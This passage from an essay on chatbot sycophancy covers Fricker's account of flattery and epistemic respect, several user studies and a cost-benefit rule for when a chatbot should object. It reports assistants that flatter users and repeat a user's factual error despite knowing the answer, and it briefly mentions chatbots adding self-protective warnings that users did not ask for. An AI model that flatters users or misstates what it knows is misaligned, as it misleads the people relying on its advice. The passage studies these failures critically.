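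The chatbot would do better to dispute the claim about the lights without judging the man's sanity. It could also take his fear seriously and encourage him to see a doctor or talk to someone he trusts. He may still feel judged, but if the chatbot agreed with him, he would have no help in questioning the belief.

### Whether flattery is disrespectful

Someone who respects a person as a knower responds to her reasons, so that a better argument gets a better response. A flatterer can seem respectful because he never tells anyone that she is wrong, but he would praise her whatever she said. Fricker describes a professor who relies on a junior colleague to criticise a paper before a conference. He lets her down because he admires her too much to find fault with it.

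However, Fricker does not think the colleague does the professor an injustice, because giving her too much credibility does not insult her as a knower. She makes a tentative exception for a member of a ruling elite whom everyone has flattered since childhood, until he has become dogmatic and impervious to criticism. She thinks the people around him have to some degree made a fool of him and have probably wronged him as a knower, though the wrong comes from the accumulated flattery, not from any single instance.

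The junior colleague, however, sincerely overrates the professor's paper. Someone who notices a mistake and praises it anyway is closer to lying, and could show disrespect in a single reply. Sycophantic chatbots sometimes resemble this second person. The assistants that Sharma and colleagues tested repeated a user's error about who wrote a poem, although they could name the real poet. Even if software can't show disrespect, a company that knew about this behaviour and left it alone could be accused of disrespecting users.

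The argument has limits. A person who asks for encouragement the night before an exam may know exactly what it is worth. There is also little evidence so far that chatbots produce the arrogance in Fricker's example. After three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot, participants studied by Ibrahim and colleagues were no less intellectually humble than users of a neutral one, and did not rate themselves significantly higher relative to the average person. But three weeks is much shorter than a privileged upbringing, so the study does not rule out a slower effect.

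### What people choose

That trial was one of five preregistered studies in which Ibrahim and colleagues asked a total of 3,075 Americans about advice on personal matters. In the first, 228 people said they valued understanding and reassurance much more from someone close to them than from AI, but valued information about equally from both. In the second, 391 people talked to a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. They rated the sycophantic one higher for understanding and reassurance, but not for information.

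The third study measured what 592 people expected from their next conversation with a friend, relative or partner. Those who had just used the sycophantic chatbot expected to need slightly more effort to make that person understand them. They were also more likely to feel they had already talked about the problem enough.

In the three-week trial, the researchers assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. The chatbot users had 12 conversations on topics where agreement could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Users of the sycophantic chatbot became almost as inclined to take personal problems to it as to friends and family. The gap between the two was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, than among users of the neutral chatbot. They spent as much time with other people but were slightly less satisfied with that time,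 at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70. These effects are small, and satisfaction was an exploratory measure.

The results for the challenging chatbot bear most directly on the sixth premise. Its users felt less understood than users of the sycophantic chatbot, found the conversations less helpful, felt worse afterwards and were less inclined to act on the advice. However, dropout did not differ significantly between the three chatbots, and about 84 per cent of all chatbot users finished the 12 conversations. The chatbots also did not differ in their effect on emotional well-being over the three weeks.

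This is some evidence that people will put up with a chatbot that challenges them. But the researchers paid participants, with a $10 bonus for finishing, and ordinary users have no such incentive to continue. They also set up the chatbot to look for flaws and contradictions, so the trial can't show how people would respond to one that objected only with good reason.

In the fifth study, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three chatbots, which were unlabelled, and chose the one they most wanted to keep talking to. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen by 54.6 per cent, when a third would be expected by chance. People who chose it were especially likely to say that it had understood them best, and more likely than those who chose the challenging one to call their choice the easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than anyone else to say that their choice gave the most useful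 advice. Those who chose the challenging chatbot more often said that its advice was the most objective.

People can therefore prefer flattery without mistaking it for better advice. Almost half (45.4 per cent) chose one of the other chatbots. Each conversation lasted only three turns, and people were choosing which chatbot to keep talking to. Someone might prefer to chat with the sycophantic one and still want the challenging one to check her plan for her savings.

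### Accuracy and feeling respected

In the first study in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, 200 Americans discussed three policies, such as a ban on single-use plastics, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4 mini. They then rated on a five-point scale how respectfully it had treated their viewpoint and how satisfied they were. In a separate test without participants, the researchers asked each version factual questions and repeatedly pressed it to accept a wrong answer.

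| | Objective | Ordinary | Mildly sycophantic | Strongly sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual answers right after pressure | 81.9% | 59.6% | 44.7% | 8.7% |
| Respect, compared with objective | – | +0.78 | +0.71 | +0.81 |
| Satisfaction, compared with objective | – | +0.64 | +0.47 | +0.52 |
| Discussions in which users changed their rating of the policy | 36.1% | 37.7% | 35.7% | 38.9% |

(The differences in respect and satisfaction allow for the topic and for people's initial views.)

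People felt less respected by the objective version, although it was instructed to be respectful. They also trusted it less than the ordinary version. They changed their opinions about as often with all four versions. The objective version's average score for respect was still 3.66, above the midpoint of the scale, so most people probably did not feel insulted. Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the ordinary one.

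These results do not show that people knowingly prefer wrong answers, because participants discussed policies on which reasonable people differ and never saw the factual test. The objective version also had instructions to skip unnecessary praise and keep its replies brief, so people may have disliked the lack of courtesies more than the disagreement. If so, a designer could restore the courtesies without removing the disagreement.

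Feeling respected is also different from being recognized as a knower. The researchers told the strongly sycophantic version never to say that a user was wrong and to back down whenever she objected. Her reasons made no difference to whether it backed down, yet its average score for respect was 4.47.

In the second study, 198 people drafted two emails of complaint and revised them after feedback from one of the four versions. Users of the objective version added about 15 words on average, compared with 7 to 9 for the others. The final emails, graded by another language model, did not differ significantly in quality. The task was fairly easy, so there may have been little for franker feedback to improve.

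### Who decides when a chatbot objects

One remedy is for the chatbot to challenge only users who ask for it. Their consent answers the charge of paternalism and may reduce reactance. But the people who most need to be challenged may never ask. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that offering a choice of styles is unlikely to be enough, because most people in their study picked the sycophantic one.

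It is also unclear how far consent extends. Someone who turned on criticism for her business plan has not obviously agreed to it when she later writes about her divorce. Separate settings for different subjects would help. Opt-in challenge is the easiest remedy for a company to accept, because it drives nobody away. The company can also point to the setting in response to complaints about sycophancy, and keep the agreeable default for users who don't opt in.

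A chatbot could instead challenge people by default and let them opt out. This would reach users who never open the settings, but it would be somewhat paternalistic, especially if they don't know that the chatbot has instructions to disagree. Telling users this at the start would help, as would letting them easily end the challenges by saying something like "I've decided, just help me fill in the form." The chatbot could state its objection once and then help, much as developers' written rules already suggest.

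In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people were more willing to return to a chatbot that endorsed them, so a company that challenged its users by default could lose some of them to a competitor that did not. A shared industry standard would reduce this disadvantage, but whoever set it would have to decide how much disagreement is good for all users.

The most attractive option is to object only where the stakes or the evidence warrant it. Let *q* be the chance that the objection is right, *B* the benefit of raising it if it is right, and *C* the cost of raising it if it is wrong. The chatbot should object when

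$$qB > (1-q)\,C, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad q > \frac{C}{B+C}$$

If the benefit of a sound warning about the woman's savings is nine times the harm of a mistaken one, the chatbot should speak up whenever its objection has more than a 10 per cent chance of being right. If the benefit and harm are equal, the chance must be more than 50 per cent. An unnecessary question usually does less harm than an unnecessary correction, so weak evidence may justify asking the nurse what has changed but not telling her that she is wrong. The estimate of harm must include any loss of recognition. The user often knows the stakes better than the chatbot does; for example, if the woman can afford to lose the money, the benefit *B* is much smaller than it looks.

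A company has to estimate these quantities, and commercial pressure can distort its estimates. Tuning on immediate approval could make the chatbot object too rarely, as with the GPT-4o update. Fear of lawsuits may make it object too often when it gives health and legal advice, with warnings that protect the company more than the user.

Some customers may pay for disagreement, such as auditors who want help questioning what their clients tell them. The finding that extra flattery earned no higher ratings suggests that chatbot companies could remove some of it without losing approval. They could learn more by asking users again after a month, since a user may give an objection about a business a thumbs-down within seconds and only later check that business's accounts.
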